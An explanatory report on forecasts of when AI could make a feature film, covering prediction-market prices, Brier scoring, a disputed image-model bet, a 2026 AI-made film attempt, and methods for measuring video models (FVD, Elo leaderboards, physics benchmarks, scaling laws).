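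Forecasters on Metaculus gave a similar probability for a different event. They put a 25% chance on an AI film reaching first place by 21 January 2027 and a 50% chance on it happening by 28 June 2029. A straight line between those dates gives about 35% by the start of 2028, close to the probability on Manifold in 2025. But one event could easily happen without the other. If a laboratory made a brilliant film but only demonstrated it, that would settle Alexander's question and leave the one on Metaculus open. The Metaculus forecasters also disagreed widely about the date. The middle half of their distribution runs from January 2027 to July 2038, and 5.4% of it lies beyond 2199.

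FutureSearch called its own tightened version "very unlikely" in July 2026. It reasoned that an AI would have to produce a 90-minute film from a single prompt while also keeping the characters consistent, the plot coherent and the sound professional. It also expected companies to make more money from tools that help filmmakers than from tools that replace them. But it acknowledged that a language model could plan the film and direct separate models for pictures, voices and music, and that a large laboratory could demonstrate this privately. It cited Google's partnership of about $75 million with the film company A24 as a sign of interest in long AI video.

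FutureSearch lists clip lengths of 8 to 20 seconds as evidence of how far models still have to go. Clips of 30 seconds have appeared since, but this changes little because most shots in a film are shorter than that. Models still can't make hundreds of shots hold together as a film.

### What the Manifold price has done since 2024

The recorded prices of Alexander's market are few:

- February 2024, before OpenAI showed Sora: about 30%
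- February 2024, after: about 40%
- 23 February 2025: 40%
- 24 May 2025: 38%
- 18 April 2026: 26%
- 10 June 2026: 32%

The first two come from Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024), and the last comes from Accrue's *Markets by Scott Alexander*, a page that tracks his questions. The others come from dated copies of the market's page on Manifold, including those from February and May 2025.

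The size of the Sora jump shows how strongly traders took the demonstration as evidence. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × P(demonstration | film by 2028) / P(demonstration | no film by 2028)

The odds rose from 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 to 0.40/0.60 = 0.67, a moderate update by a factor of about 1.6. The traders behaved as if a demonstration like Sora's were 1.6 times as likely in a world that would have AI films by 2028 as in one that wouldn't. Alexander thought that what remained "seems like something that requires incremental improvement rather than a grand breakthrough". His crude method was to have GPT-4 write an outline in 100 parts and have Sora generate a one-minute video of each part.

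Part of the jump may have been a recovery, since Alexander remarked that the price had fallen a lot between late 2023 and early 2024, and he didn't know why. If a price can move that far without news, a ten-point move in the same week as news is weaker evidence of what people learned from it.

The price was still 40% a year later, when customers could use Sora. In late May 2025, after Google's Veo 3 added sound to its clips, it was 38%. Sound removed a real obstacle, since a modern film needs it, and traders were posting clips that one of them called "really spooky good". Perhaps they had already expected sound to arrive before 2028, and good forecasters should change their estimates little when an expected step happens, however impressive it looks.

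OpenAI's decision to drop Sora visibly affected forecasts in 2026. An automated trader called it "a major negative signal" and estimated the chance of a film at 12 to 15%. One person who had sold on the news admitted to being hasty. Others answered that a costly app had closed and that nothing showed the research had ended. Theirs was the better reading, because a company's choice of how to use its chips is some evidence about money and much weaker evidence about what a model can do.

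A falling price also doesn't always mean that people have become more pessimistic. If nothing has happened yet, less time remains for it to happen. Suppose the chance of a breakthrough were the same every month. With m months left,

P(film by the deadline) = 1 − e^(−hm)

A price of 40% with 46 months to go means h = 0.011. By April 2026 only 20 months were left, and the same h gives 20%. The actual price was 26%, so on this model the traders had become more optimistic about the pace of progress. The model is too simple, because abilities build on each other. Most of the chance should therefore lie near the end, and the price should have fallen more slowly than the model predicts. Still, anyone comparing prices from different years should first allow for some decline caused by having less time left.

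### Forecasts that can already be scored

For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability of yes and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

RAND's question appeared on INFER, its platform for crowd forecasts, in 2023. It asked whether Netflix or one of five other services would release an AI-generated film or episode before 1 September of that year. The final crowd forecast was 1%, and no such release happened:

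(0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001

The score is almost perfect and proves little. It uses the last forecast before the question closed, when there was hardly any time left for a surprise. The criteria also made a yes improbable from the start, because a few AI-generated scenes or backgrounds didn't count. And a single result cannot distinguish a well-judged 1% from an overconfident one. Suppose the true chance had been 10%. A forecaster who said 1% would still have scored 0.0001 nine times out of ten, and 0.98 the tenth time. Over many such questions,

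- saying 1%: 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.9801 = 0.098
- saying 10%: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.090

Honesty wins on average, but the difference is small, and it takes a long series of questions to show up.

Metaculus' *When will OpenAI publicly release Sora, its text-to-video model?* (2024) opened in April 2024. The median forecast was 16 July 2025, and a quarter of the probability was on dates after 2025. OpenAI released Sora Turbo on 9 December 2024. If that counts as the release, the median was 219 days too late. The release came less than eight months after the question opened, compared with the fifteen months implied by the median.

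The forecasters had put only a 25% chance on a release before 7 April 2025. Treated as a yes-or-no forecast with that deadline, this scores (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56, much worse than a 50% forecast, which would score 0.25. Only 20 people took part, so the result is weak evidence about crowds in general. It also depends on counting Sora Turbo as "Sora", though it was a different model from the one in the preview, and on counting a launch that left out most of Europe as a release. A carefully written question would have specified whether each of these counted.

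In February 2023, Alexander gave a 40% chance that by 2028 an AI could make a short cartoon clip that "kind of resembles what you want". Products available in 2025 already fit that description. If he grades the forecast as true, its Brier score will be (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36, so he considerably underestimated the easy part of his film question. He gave the hard part a 2% chance, and it is still unresolved.

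### The bet on image models

In June 2022 Alexander made a bet about still images that shows how much can go wrong between asking a reasonable question and settling it. OpenAI's new image model, DALL-E 2, could draw all the things named in a prompt but often mixed up how they were related. For example, it put lipstick meant for a fox on an astronaut. Researchers call the ability to combine the pieces correctly "compositionality". Alexander expected the problem to go away "with a few months of future research". A reader called Vitor thought solving it was as hard as building a general intelligence, because the model would need an internal picture of the world.

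They bet $100 on five prompts. One asked for a stained-glass image set in a library, where a raven perches on a woman's shoulder and holds a key in its mouth. The others involved a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail, a fox wearing lipstick, and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. On 1 June 2025 the best available model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was right "in every particular". If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

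Three months later, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had depicted three of the prompts correctly. Imagen would not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he counted one robot as a farmer because it wore a small hat. Another Google model, Parti, got two prompts right and a third only on its eleventh image, one more than the bet allowed.

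Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate the output of AI models, asked ten of its raters to check. Only the cat clearly passed. The raters split five to five on the llama, whose bell looked more like a globe, and none of them saw a farmer. Surge AI also asked people who had not seen the prompts to guess them from the images. They described a bell hanging from the llama's snout or around its neck, and nobody mentioned its tail. Hiding the prompt is a good way to judge a generated picture, because people who know what should be there tend to find it. Alexander withdrew his claim and added it to his public list of mistakes, according to Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Edwin Chen*.

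The bet then became a question on prediction markets, where users put a 62% chance on some model passing by the end of 2023. In January 2024 Surge AI tested two models again. DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine images out of ten and the farmer in two, but it failed the other prompts every time. Midjourney got none of its 50 images right. Two prompts out of five were not enough to pass, so the answer was no, and the 62% forecast scores 0.38. Some traders were furious with the judge, Surge AI's Edwin Chen. They had a point, since two of the fox pictures came close, but the terms required images to be right "in every particular", and a forecaster who ignores such a phrase is answering a different question from the one that will be judged.

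Judging only the best of ten images made the test easier than it looks, just as choosing the best clips for a launch page makes a model look better than it is. A model that draws the farmer correctly in one image out of five has an 89% chance of passing that prompt in ten tries. In the comments to Marcus (2022), someone writing as Alexander's opponent says he realised this shortly after making the bet but did not think it right to back out.

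By the end of 2024 the result was disputed again. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* counted four prompts out of five for Google's Imagen 3. Alexander reviewed a claim about the model from that December and counted three, which would have been enough to win. He could not reach Chen for a ruling, so he let the bet run to its end. On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts on ChatGPT's 4o model, which got all five right on the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and Alexander announced it on 8 July. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* concedes that the judges were probably right to reject the earlier models, which had got some prompts right by coincidence.

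Alexander was wrong about "a few months" but won the bet, which had a three-year deadline. Vitor was wrong that the task would need something close to general intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, objected that success on some prompts does not show mastery of compositionality (Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*). He is right about the logic, and Alexander's own post includes a harder prompt that 4o failed, which asked for a fox with lipstick, a red basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten argued about whether the ball was red or orange, and one measured the colour of the pixels. But the bet covered only five prompts, and its result was clear by 2025.

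Five still images led to three years of argument, so a two-hour film will lead to more. A film question modelled on this bet would need at least a fixed prompt, a limit on attempts, and viewers who report what they saw before they learn the prompt.

### A feature-length attempt in July 2026

In July 2026 the owner of a small YouTube channel tried to have language models make an entire film. The task of Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, was to adapt William Hope Hodgson's novel *The House on the Borderland*. It wrote the storyboard and the software, directed eleven other models from several companies, and supervised hours of video generation. The finished film runs for about an hour and 48 minutes (6,454 seconds). Its maker was willing to be credited for it but called it a failure by the standards of films.

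Fable could work for hours on its own but was poor at judging durations. Its first storyboard came to 49 minutes for a book that takes five hours to read aloud, and a second language model that reviewed it reported no problem. Fable also kept putting several actions and a line of dialogue into a single eight-second shot.

The video models added errors of their own. Google's Veo 3.1, which made most of the film, confused left and right, gave lines to the wrong character, and turned the novel's swine-like monsters into ordinary pigs. One viewer noticed that characters admired a waterfall while looking in the opposite direction. Regenerating a failed shot helped less than one might expect, because shots that failed once were much more likely to fail again.

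After watching a cut, the maker would write around 400 lines of corrections. The language models fixed the large groups of errors and then stopped, so the maker still saw the same mistakes at the third or fifth viewing. The models also had difficulty judging picture and sound, and often could not identify whether a bad shot came from a bad instruction or from the video model.

The project produced 6,358 clips and used 849 of them, about 13%. At Gemini Omni Flash's price that summer of ten cents a second, the footage in the film would cost $645, and all the footage produced would cost $5,146.

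Some of Manifold's traders argued that a good clip is far from a good film, because errors accumulate. If each of 849 shots has a 99% chance of being free of obvious mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole film is free of them is 0.99⁸⁴⁹, or 0.02%. At 99.9% per shot, it is 43%. Other traders answered that the model doesn't have to be reliable, because if one clip in 50 is good enough, a second AI can discard the rest, and only the cost of generation matters. At ten cents a second, fifty attempts at 6,454 seconds of film would cost about $32,000, which a studio could easily afford.

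The July attempt weakens this second argument where it had seemed strongest. The maker, a hobbyist, had a limited budget, but the bigger problems were that the AI could not reliably recognise bad clips and that repeated attempts tended to fail in the same way. So both assumptions behind the filter were wrong, at least for these models. The maker expects all these problems to be solved by the end of 2027, which would be just in time for Alexander's deadline.

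The film is long enough for every question in the table. It doesn't meet the quality requirement in Alexander's question, or the one on human help, since a person watched each cut and sent back corrections. It might be close to the standard of *The Room*, depending on how tolerant the judge is. It would not count as a film made for less than $100 even at Google's lower November 2026 price of seven cents a second, because the finished footage alone would cost about $450.

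## Measuring what present models can do

Anyone forecasting the next model needs to know how good the present ones are, which is hard to establish. In the bet on image models, ten raters split evenly over a llama's bell, and a video gives people far more to disagree about. Researchers measure video models in three main ways. They compute a distance between a model's clips and real video, ask people to choose between two clips, or give the model tasks and have people or software score the results.

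### Distance from real video

The usual distance is Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). A network trained to recognise human actions converts each clip into a list of numbers, called features. Software then computes the mean μ of the features and their covariance Σ, which describes how they spread and vary together. It does this for a set of real clips (r) and a set of generated ones (g):

FVD = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

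where Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, this is just the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If real clips average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and generated ones average 13 with a standard deviation of 1, the distance is 3² + 1² = 10. Lower is better.

Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, tested how strongly FVD responds to motion. They warped every frame of real videos in the same way and got an FVD of 317. When they warped each frame differently and slightly less strongly, the picture wobbled badly, but the score improved to 311. In a larger test on six video datasets, making the motion worse while keeping the quality of single frames equal raised FVD by 3.6% to 35.7%.

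FVD is less sensitive to motion than to appearance largely because of its feature network, which can recognise "playing saxophone" by finding a saxophone, without tracking how the musician moves. When Ge and colleagues replaced it with a network that had learned from unlabelled video, FVD rose five times as much for one kind of distortion. They also drastically lowered the ordinary FVD by choosing carefully among clips in which nothing moved. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) reuses their distortions to estimate how much of a distance is associated with appearance and how much with flicker.

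FVD values can't be compared across different collections of videos. The same levels of distortion gave an FVD of 211 on time-lapse footage of the sky and 1,460 on clips of human actions. Engineers can still use FVD to compare two training runs against the same real videos, but it is of little use to forecasters because it measures the distance between two large sets of clips, not whether a model can show a glass breaking.

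### Preference ratings

On a preference leaderboard, people watch two clips made from the same prompt and vote for one without knowing which model made which. The site converts the votes into ratings on the Elo scale used in chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the share of comparisons that A should win is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Only the difference between the ratings matters:

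- 50 points: 57%
- 100 points: 64%
- 200 points: 76%
- 400 points: 91%

A developer that announces a 50-point lead is therefore announcing that people still prefer the rival's clip 43% of the time.

The table gives ratings for models released up to May 2026, taken from the *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The company runs separate rankings for video with and without sound.

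| Model (developer) | With sound | Without sound |
|---|---|---|
| HappyHorse-1.0 (Alibaba) | 1,211 | 1,357 |
| Seedance 2.0, 720p (ByteDance) | 1,211 | 1,273 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni, 1080p (Kuaishou) | 1,099 | 1,232 |
| Kling 3.0, 1080p (Kuaishou) | 1,093 | 1,250 |
| Grok Imagine Video (xAI) | 1,078 | 1,233 |
| LTX-2.3 Fast (Lightricks) | 976 | 1,125 |
| LTX-2 Fast (Lightricks) | 929 | 1,130 |

HappyHorse and Seedance 2.0 tie when people hear the sound, but without it HappyHorse should win 62% of comparisons. LTX-2.3 Fast beats its predecessor 57% of the time with sound and about half the time without. A model's two ratings can't be compared with each other because each ranking has its own scale, so HappyHorse's rating being 146 points lower with sound doesn't show that it performs worse with sound.

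Models far apart in rank can also have similar ratings. In the ranking with sound, places 3 to 13 lie within 27 points, so the third model should beat the thirteenth only 54% of the time. Most of these ratings are uncertain by about 9 points either way. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports that when xAI launched Grok Imagine 1.0, the model came first in text-to-video on Artificial Analysis and fourth on a rival site, LM Arena. The disagreement between the sites was small, because on LM Arena the model was only nine points behind Google's Veo 3.1, which amounts to losing to it 51% of the time.

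By mid-November 2026, at least one open model was in Artificial Analysis's top three, according to gen-ai.news. The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking* reported that H3 ranked second in text-to-video when MiniMax released its weights in the summer. On the other large site, now called Arena, Seedance 2.0 was sixth, Seedance 2.5 seventh and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 eighth in the week to 15 November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

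Ten weeks earlier, Wan 3.0 had entered the same ranking in the top three, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Newer models may have overtaken it, or its rating may have settled lower as more people voted, and neither would mean that its clips had become worse.

Ratings are more stable than ranks, but they are still relative. On 6 March 2026 the leader in Arena (2026) was a Google model with 1,381 points. By 12 May a ByteDance model led with 1,457, while OpenAI's best entry had moved from 1,367 to 1,368. The top rating rose 76 points in about two months, but this doesn't show how much better the new leader was in any particular respect, since people may have preferred its lighting or its faces.

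"Will a model reach 1,600 on Arena by June?" is a poor forecast question because the site could rescale its ratings. A better question is whether a model will beat Seedance 2.0 in 75% of comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of 191 points. The question would also have to specify the prompts and whether the clips have sound, and either Seedance 2.0 or enough of its clips would have to remain available.

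Developers also run their own preference tests. In one by Black Forest Labs, a German developer, its own FLUX 3 Video came first with 1,135 points for text-to-video and 1,051 for image-to-video, ahead of Gemini Omni Flash, H3 and Seedance 2.0, according to The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs makes FLUX 3 Video generally available*. These scores can't be compared with those on Artificial Analysis, where Seedance 2.0 has 1,211, because the two scales are unrelated. A company that runs its own test can also choose the prompts, the opponents and the raters. Its result may be right, but a forecaster should give it much less weight than a first place on an independent site.

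### Benchmarks that score separate qualities

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. VBench (2024) scores videos separately on qualities such as smooth motion, absence of flicker, a subject that keeps its identity, and agreement with the prompt. VBench-2.0 (2025) added common sense and physical plausibility. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, point out that such tests show whether a video is coherent and fits its prompt, but not whether events unfold as they would in a real experiment. A clip can also get a high score for absence of flicker just because nothing in it moves.

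Separate scores are more useful for forecasting than one total, because a forecaster can pick the score closest to the ability in question. But as models improve, scores on the easier abilities approach their maximum and stop distinguishing between models. Researchers then write harder tests, whose scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. Several successors from 2026 focus on science. *SciWorldBench* (2026) tests videos of scientific experiments. It cites Sci-VBench, which covers knowledge and reasoning in scientific fields, and GeoFlip, which covers physics that depends on geometry.

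Many benchmarks score videos with a vision-language model, a language model that can also process images. PhyGenBench, for example, has 160 prompts covering 27 physical laws. Its scoring checks whether the expected phenomenon appears, whether events happen in the right order, and whether the video looks natural. *Get the Next Moment Right* (2026) reports that LTX-Video 0.9.8, an older Lightricks model, scores 0.57 out of 1 for the phenomenon but only 0.33 for the order.

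An automatic judge can score thousands of clips cheaply, but it is weakest on physics, where researchers need it most. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4% of questions about the objects in videos, but only 64.6% of those about physics. A video model's score could therefore rise by a few points just because the judge misses more of its errors.

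### Comparing clips with real experiments

A benchmark can avoid relying on a judge by comparing a model's video with film of what really happens. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 experiments with solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets for the Physics-IQ benchmark, which they describe in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They recorded each experiment twice from three angles, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A model receives either the first three seconds or only the last frame of that clip, and has to generate the next five seconds. Most models also get a description that doesn't reveal the outcome. In one scene, the first domino in a row is tipping over and a rubber duck stands in the middle of the row, so the dominoes beyond the duck should stay up.

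Software then compares the generated video with the real one in four ways:

- where something moves
- where and when it moves
- where and how much it moves
- how far the pixels differ in colour and brightness

The first three measure overlap. If something moves in 100 cells of the real picture and in 80 of the generated one, and 60 cells are common to both, the overlap is 60 / (100 + 80 − 60) = 0.5. Even two real recordings of the same experiment have an average overlap in location of just 0.678. Motamed and colleagues therefore scale the final score so that a second real recording gets 100.

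The best of eight models, a version of Google's VideoPoet that received several frames, scored 29.5. The best model that received a single frame was Runway Gen 3, with 22.8. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0.

Sora's clips nevertheless looked the most real. The researchers showed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, pairs of real and generated videos and asked which was generated. Gemini was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, hardly better than guessing, and at least 74.8% of the time for every other model. Across the eight models, the correlation between visual realism and physics scores was −0.46, which was not statistically significant. Motamed and colleagues conclude that realism does not imply physical understanding.

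The conclusion is sound, but eight models are too few to show that visual realism and physical accuracy are unrelated, because a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 in either direction to be statistically significant. Individual examples are more convincing. Runway Gen 3 was given a scene in which someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water. Every frame of its continuation looked good, but it showed a candle appearing from nowhere and catching fire, which is impossible.

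Sora came last partly because it often cut to another shot when the prompt asked for a fixed camera, and a cut ruins a comparison of pixels. The researchers expected a version that followed this instruction to score much higher. Physics-IQ scores therefore reflect instruction following as well as physics, and a plausible outcome can score poorly because it differs from the filmed one.

### The 2026 audit of Physics-IQ

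Rädsch and colleagues checked the benchmark and found that 69 of the 198 test prompts were unclear, and some were wrong. In 59 videos, something moved that had nothing to do with the experiment. They corrected the prompts and videos, and rewrote the prompts in the form each developer recommends. The new prompts also state that the scene contains only what the text describes. Without that sentence, Alibaba's Wan 2.2 had added a hand to a scene of a rubber duck meant to sit still on a table.

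They then tested six models that start from an image, with four runs each. The table shows how much the new prompts changed the scores when everything else was the same.

| Model (developer) | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video (xAI) | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 (Tencent) | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 (Alibaba) | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-N (Nvidia) | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | 15.7 | 26.5 |
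| P-Video (Pruna AI) | 23.8 | 25.3 |

Four of the fifteen pairs of models change order. Wan drops from first place to third, and P-Video falls behind both Cosmos and Sora. The new prompts imitate an experienced user's, so their results are closer to what a model can do at its best. The results from the old prompts are a better guide to what ordinary customers will get, unless the product has a prompt rewriter that makes similar changes.

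The audit also found an unannounced change. With the old prompts and the original scoring, Sora 2 scored 42.8 in October 2025, shortly after its release, but 12.7 in April 2026, a drop of 70%. The October figure comes from a single run, but the April runs varied by less than one point, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The April clips had unwanted camera movement, so Sora 2 may have become worse at keeping the camera still rather than at physics. OpenAI could have changed the model, the prompt rewriter or something else in the service. The researchers list the version they tested in April as "v2025-10", so the version name alone would not have revealed the change.

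The best score depends heavily on which models are tested, which makes it hard to draw a trend. The best score from a single frame rose from 22.8 in January 2025 to 42.8 that October, and a straight line through those points gives about 56 for April 2026. The best of the six models tested in April 2026 scored 35.4 with the old prompts and scoring. Better models may have existed, since the six did not include Seedance or Veo.

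Physics-IQ has also become a target. Rädsch and colleagues mention a public competition in 2025 and methods that optimise directly for the task. OpenAI and other developers quote the score when they claim that their models have improved at physics. Scores could therefore rise faster than the ability they are supposed to measure.

### Measuring the physics in the clip

Gao and colleagues avoid both the reference video and, for the physics, the automatic judge. Their benchmark of October 2026 has 40 tasks in which software can measure a physical relationship in the clip itself. A ball thrown at 45 degrees, for example, should rise to a quarter of the distance it covers:

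H / R = 1/4

where H is the greatest height and R is the distance to the landing point. The software can measure both in pixels, because the scale cancels out. For the same reason, it can check that two pendulums of equal length swing at the same rate without knowing how long a second is in the generated world.

Eight models made four clips for each task from the same starting image and prompt, which gives 1,280 clips. A vision-language model first gives each clip a consistency score C from 0 to 100, which reflects whether the objects persist and the event is visible. The measurements give a physics score P, also up to 100. Together they make

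S = 0.15 C + 0.85 P, if C is at least 80
S = 0.15 C, otherwise

The table shows the two best models, Wan 2.2 for comparison, and six of the tasks.

| Task | Seedance 2.5 | H3 | Wan 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 97.0 | 98.2 | 93.1 |
| Charged spheres push each other apart | 98.3 | 97.2 | 15.0 |
| Light reflects from a mirror | 96.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 |
| Floating ice melts | 95.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
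| A ball falls freely | 29.5 | 25.8 | 22.7 |
| Floating ice with a stone in it melts | 15.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 40 tasks | 57.8 | 54.9 | 35.7 |

Seedance and H3 have average scores only three points apart, but one almost always gets the melting ice right and the other never does. This difference can't be predicted from the averages alone. A score of exactly 15 is also worse than it looks, because it means the clip is perfectly consistent but gets none of the physics right.

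All eight models score between 93 and 99 on the connected-vessels task, so it can't measure further progress. Free fall seems simpler but leaves much more room for improvement. Every clip passed the consistency check, but the average score was only 26.6, because the ball has to fall a distance proportional to the square of the time rather than just move downward.

An average of 57.8 doesn't mean that 58% of the clips were right. Most measurements give partial credit for near misses:

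score = 1 / (1 + |e| / a)

where e is the error and a is a tolerance that depends on the measurement. In a task with two pendulums of different lengths, a is 0.20, so an error of 20% still earns half the points and one of 5% earns 0.8. A forecaster who needs the share of acceptable clips has to choose a largest acceptable error and count again from the individual measurements.

The researchers checked their software on 480 animations that they had programmed to obey the physical laws, and it gave them an average score of 97.5 out of 100. For pairs of generated clips from the same task, the software ranked the clips the same way as a human rater in 51.6% of cases, compared with 43.4% for a vision-language model that scored the clips directly. Two human raters agreed with each other in only 56.6% of cases. Ties were allowed, so these percentages show better agreement than they would if the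 only options were the two clips. People judge fine differences in physics poorly, and the software may well be right in some of the cases where it disagrees with them.

### What to record with each score

Whoever wants to use a score a year later needs enough detail to repeat the test. For the Seedance result, the record would look like this:

| What to record | Seedance 2.5 in the test by Gao and colleagues |
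|---|---|
| Model version and date | Seedance 2.5, paper dated 7 October 2026 |
| Prompts and other inputs | one prompt and one AI-generated starting image per task, both refined in trial runs |
| Settings | 1270 × 726 pixels, 121 frames |
| Seeds | 42 to 45, if the model accepts a seed |
| Attempts | four per task, all included in the average |
| Judge | Qwen3.6-27B for consistency, measuring software for physics |

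The record should give the date of the test, which can be months before the paper's. With a hosted model, it also helps to keep the clips and rerun a few of the prompts later, which is how the change in Sora 2 was discovered. If the service has a prompt rewriter, the record should include the rewritten text or at least note that the rewriter was on. Settings also affect comparisons. In this test, Wan 2.2 generated 81 frames at 832 by 464 pixels, so the smaller format could explain part of the gap between it and Seedance.

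The record should give the number of attempts and explain how they were counted. The method in *Get the Next Moment Right* can regenerate part of a video, up to a set limit, so its scores are not comparable with those of a model that gets one try. Preference ratings come from many voters, so the record should give the number of votes, the models compared and whether the voters heard sound.

Four clips per task are enough for a rough average over 40 tasks, but not for a forecast about a single task. If a model made four clips of a falling glass and the glass broke in two of the clips, the true rate of breaking could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

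## Extrapolating training loss from computing power

Before a developer pays for a large training run, its engineers can estimate the validation loss the model will reach. They do this in four steps:

1. Train a series of small models on the same kind of video, varying their size and the length of training.
2. Measure each model's validation loss and fit a curve to the results.
3. Extend the curve to the size of the planned model and read off the loss.
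4. Train the planned model and compare.

The fitted curve is a scaling law, though it is only an empirical formula. It gives the loss as a function of the model's size, the amount of training data, or the computing power, which combines the two. For a transformer,

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D the number of tokens it processes in training, which for video means patches. Each parameter costs one multiplication and one addition per token, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again, which makes six. A model with a billion parameters and 10 billion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The formula leaves out most of the cost of attention, which is large for long clips.

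### The first curves for video

The first evidence that video models follow such curves came from OpenAI. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers on about 100 hours of video from the web, with every frame reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. An encoder turned each frame into 256 discrete codes, and the transformer predicted the codes of 16 frames one after another. This was not diffusion, and the models took no text. The loss measured how badly a model predicted the next code, in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. It depended on the model's size like this:

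L(N) = 1.01 + (N / 37,000)^(−0.24)

The 1.01 is the irreducible loss, an estimate of what would remain even with a perfect model, because the start of a clip doesn't fully determine how it continues. The second term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as the model grows, from 0.150 at 100 million parameters to 0.086 at one billion. Making the model ten times as large removes 42% of the reducible loss, but the total falls only from 1.160 to 1.096.

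Formulas of the same kind also fitted results for images and mathematical problems. The smallest video models, with around 10,000 parameters, did worse than the curve predicted.

Henighan and colleagues then extrapolated a long way to estimate that a model would need about 10¹³ parameters to predict the sixteenth frame of such a clip almost perfectly. That is about 20 times as many as MAGI-2 has, and nobody has tested the estimate. It is also a poor guide to when generated video becomes useful, since people were paying for clips from much smaller models by 2024.

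### A formula for diffusion models

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, fitted a curve to the type of model that most developers now use. Several of them worked at Kuaishou, the company behind Kling. Their formula has one term for data and one for size:

L(T, N) = (T_c / T)^a + (N_c / N)^b + L∞

- L is the validation loss.
- T is the number of training tokens.
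- N is the number of parameters.
- T_c and N_c are fitted constants that set the size of the two terms.
- a and b are fitted exponents that set how fast the terms shrink.
- L∞ is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model.

The fit gave a = 0.2917, b = 0.3188 and L∞ = 0.4856, with T_c = 0.0373 and N_c = 0.0082. The paper doesn't state the units for the last two, so readers can't calculate a loss from them. But the exponents don't depend on the units. Doubling the data reduces the first term by 18%, and doubling the model size reduces the second by 20%. Because the terms are added together, a developer who increases only the data or only the model size gains less and less.

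The four models behind the fit had between 0.017 and 0.26 billion parameters and trained on 2 to 12 billion tokens. Yin and colleagues then trained two larger models to check the fit's predictions. The first had 1.07 billion parameters, about four times as many as any model in the fit, and trained on 10 billion tokens. The prediction for it was off by 0.03%. The second had 0.72 billion parameters and trained on 140 billion tokens, almost twelve times as many as any model in the fit. The prediction for it was off by 0.15%.

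These are very good predictions, but the percentages make them look even better than they are. They are percentages of the total loss, and the irreducible part of that barely needs forecasting once the small models have revealed it. The same researchers' test on still images shows the difference. They predicted a loss of 0.6414 for an image model with 1.07 billion parameters, and it reached 0.6340, so the error was 1.17%. The irreducible loss in that fit was 0.6183:

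- predicted reducible loss: 0.6414 − 0.6183 = 0.0231
- actual reducible loss: 0.6340 − 0.6183 = 0.0157

The forecast for the part that training can change was therefore 47% too high.

### Why batch size and learning rate matter

Before each run, engineers choose the batch size, which is the amount of video the model processes before each adjustment of its weights, and the learning rate, which controls how large the adjustment is. Small batches make the adjustments noisy, while large ones allow fewer adjustments from the same data. A high learning rate makes the model overshoot late in training, and a low one makes it learn slowly at the start.

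The best learning rate and batch size change with the size of the model and the amount of data. According to the formulas Yin and colleagues fitted, a model four times as large needs a learning rate about 20% lower and a batch about 30% larger. If engineers use the same settings for every model, the settings will suit some sizes better than others. Some of the losses will then be too high, and anyone who fits a curve to them will mistake the effect of poor settings for an effect of size.

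Yin and colleagues measured the error in a fitted formula for loss by comparing two estimates of how fast the best model size grows with computing power, C. They assumed that the best size is proportional to C^k. For the first estimate of k, they trained models of several sizes with the same computing power and noted which size had the lowest loss. For the second, they calculated the best size from the formula. The two values of k should agree if the formula is right.

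| Settings | k from direct comparison | k from the formula | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all models | 0.522 | 0.364 | 30.26% |
| Tuned for each model | 0.415 | 0.429 | 3.57% |

Suppose a developer has a thousand times as much computing power as was used in the small runs. With the untuned settings, the direct comparison gives a model 37 times as large, while the formula gives one only 12 times as large. With tuned settings, the two methods give models 18 and 19 times as large, respectively.

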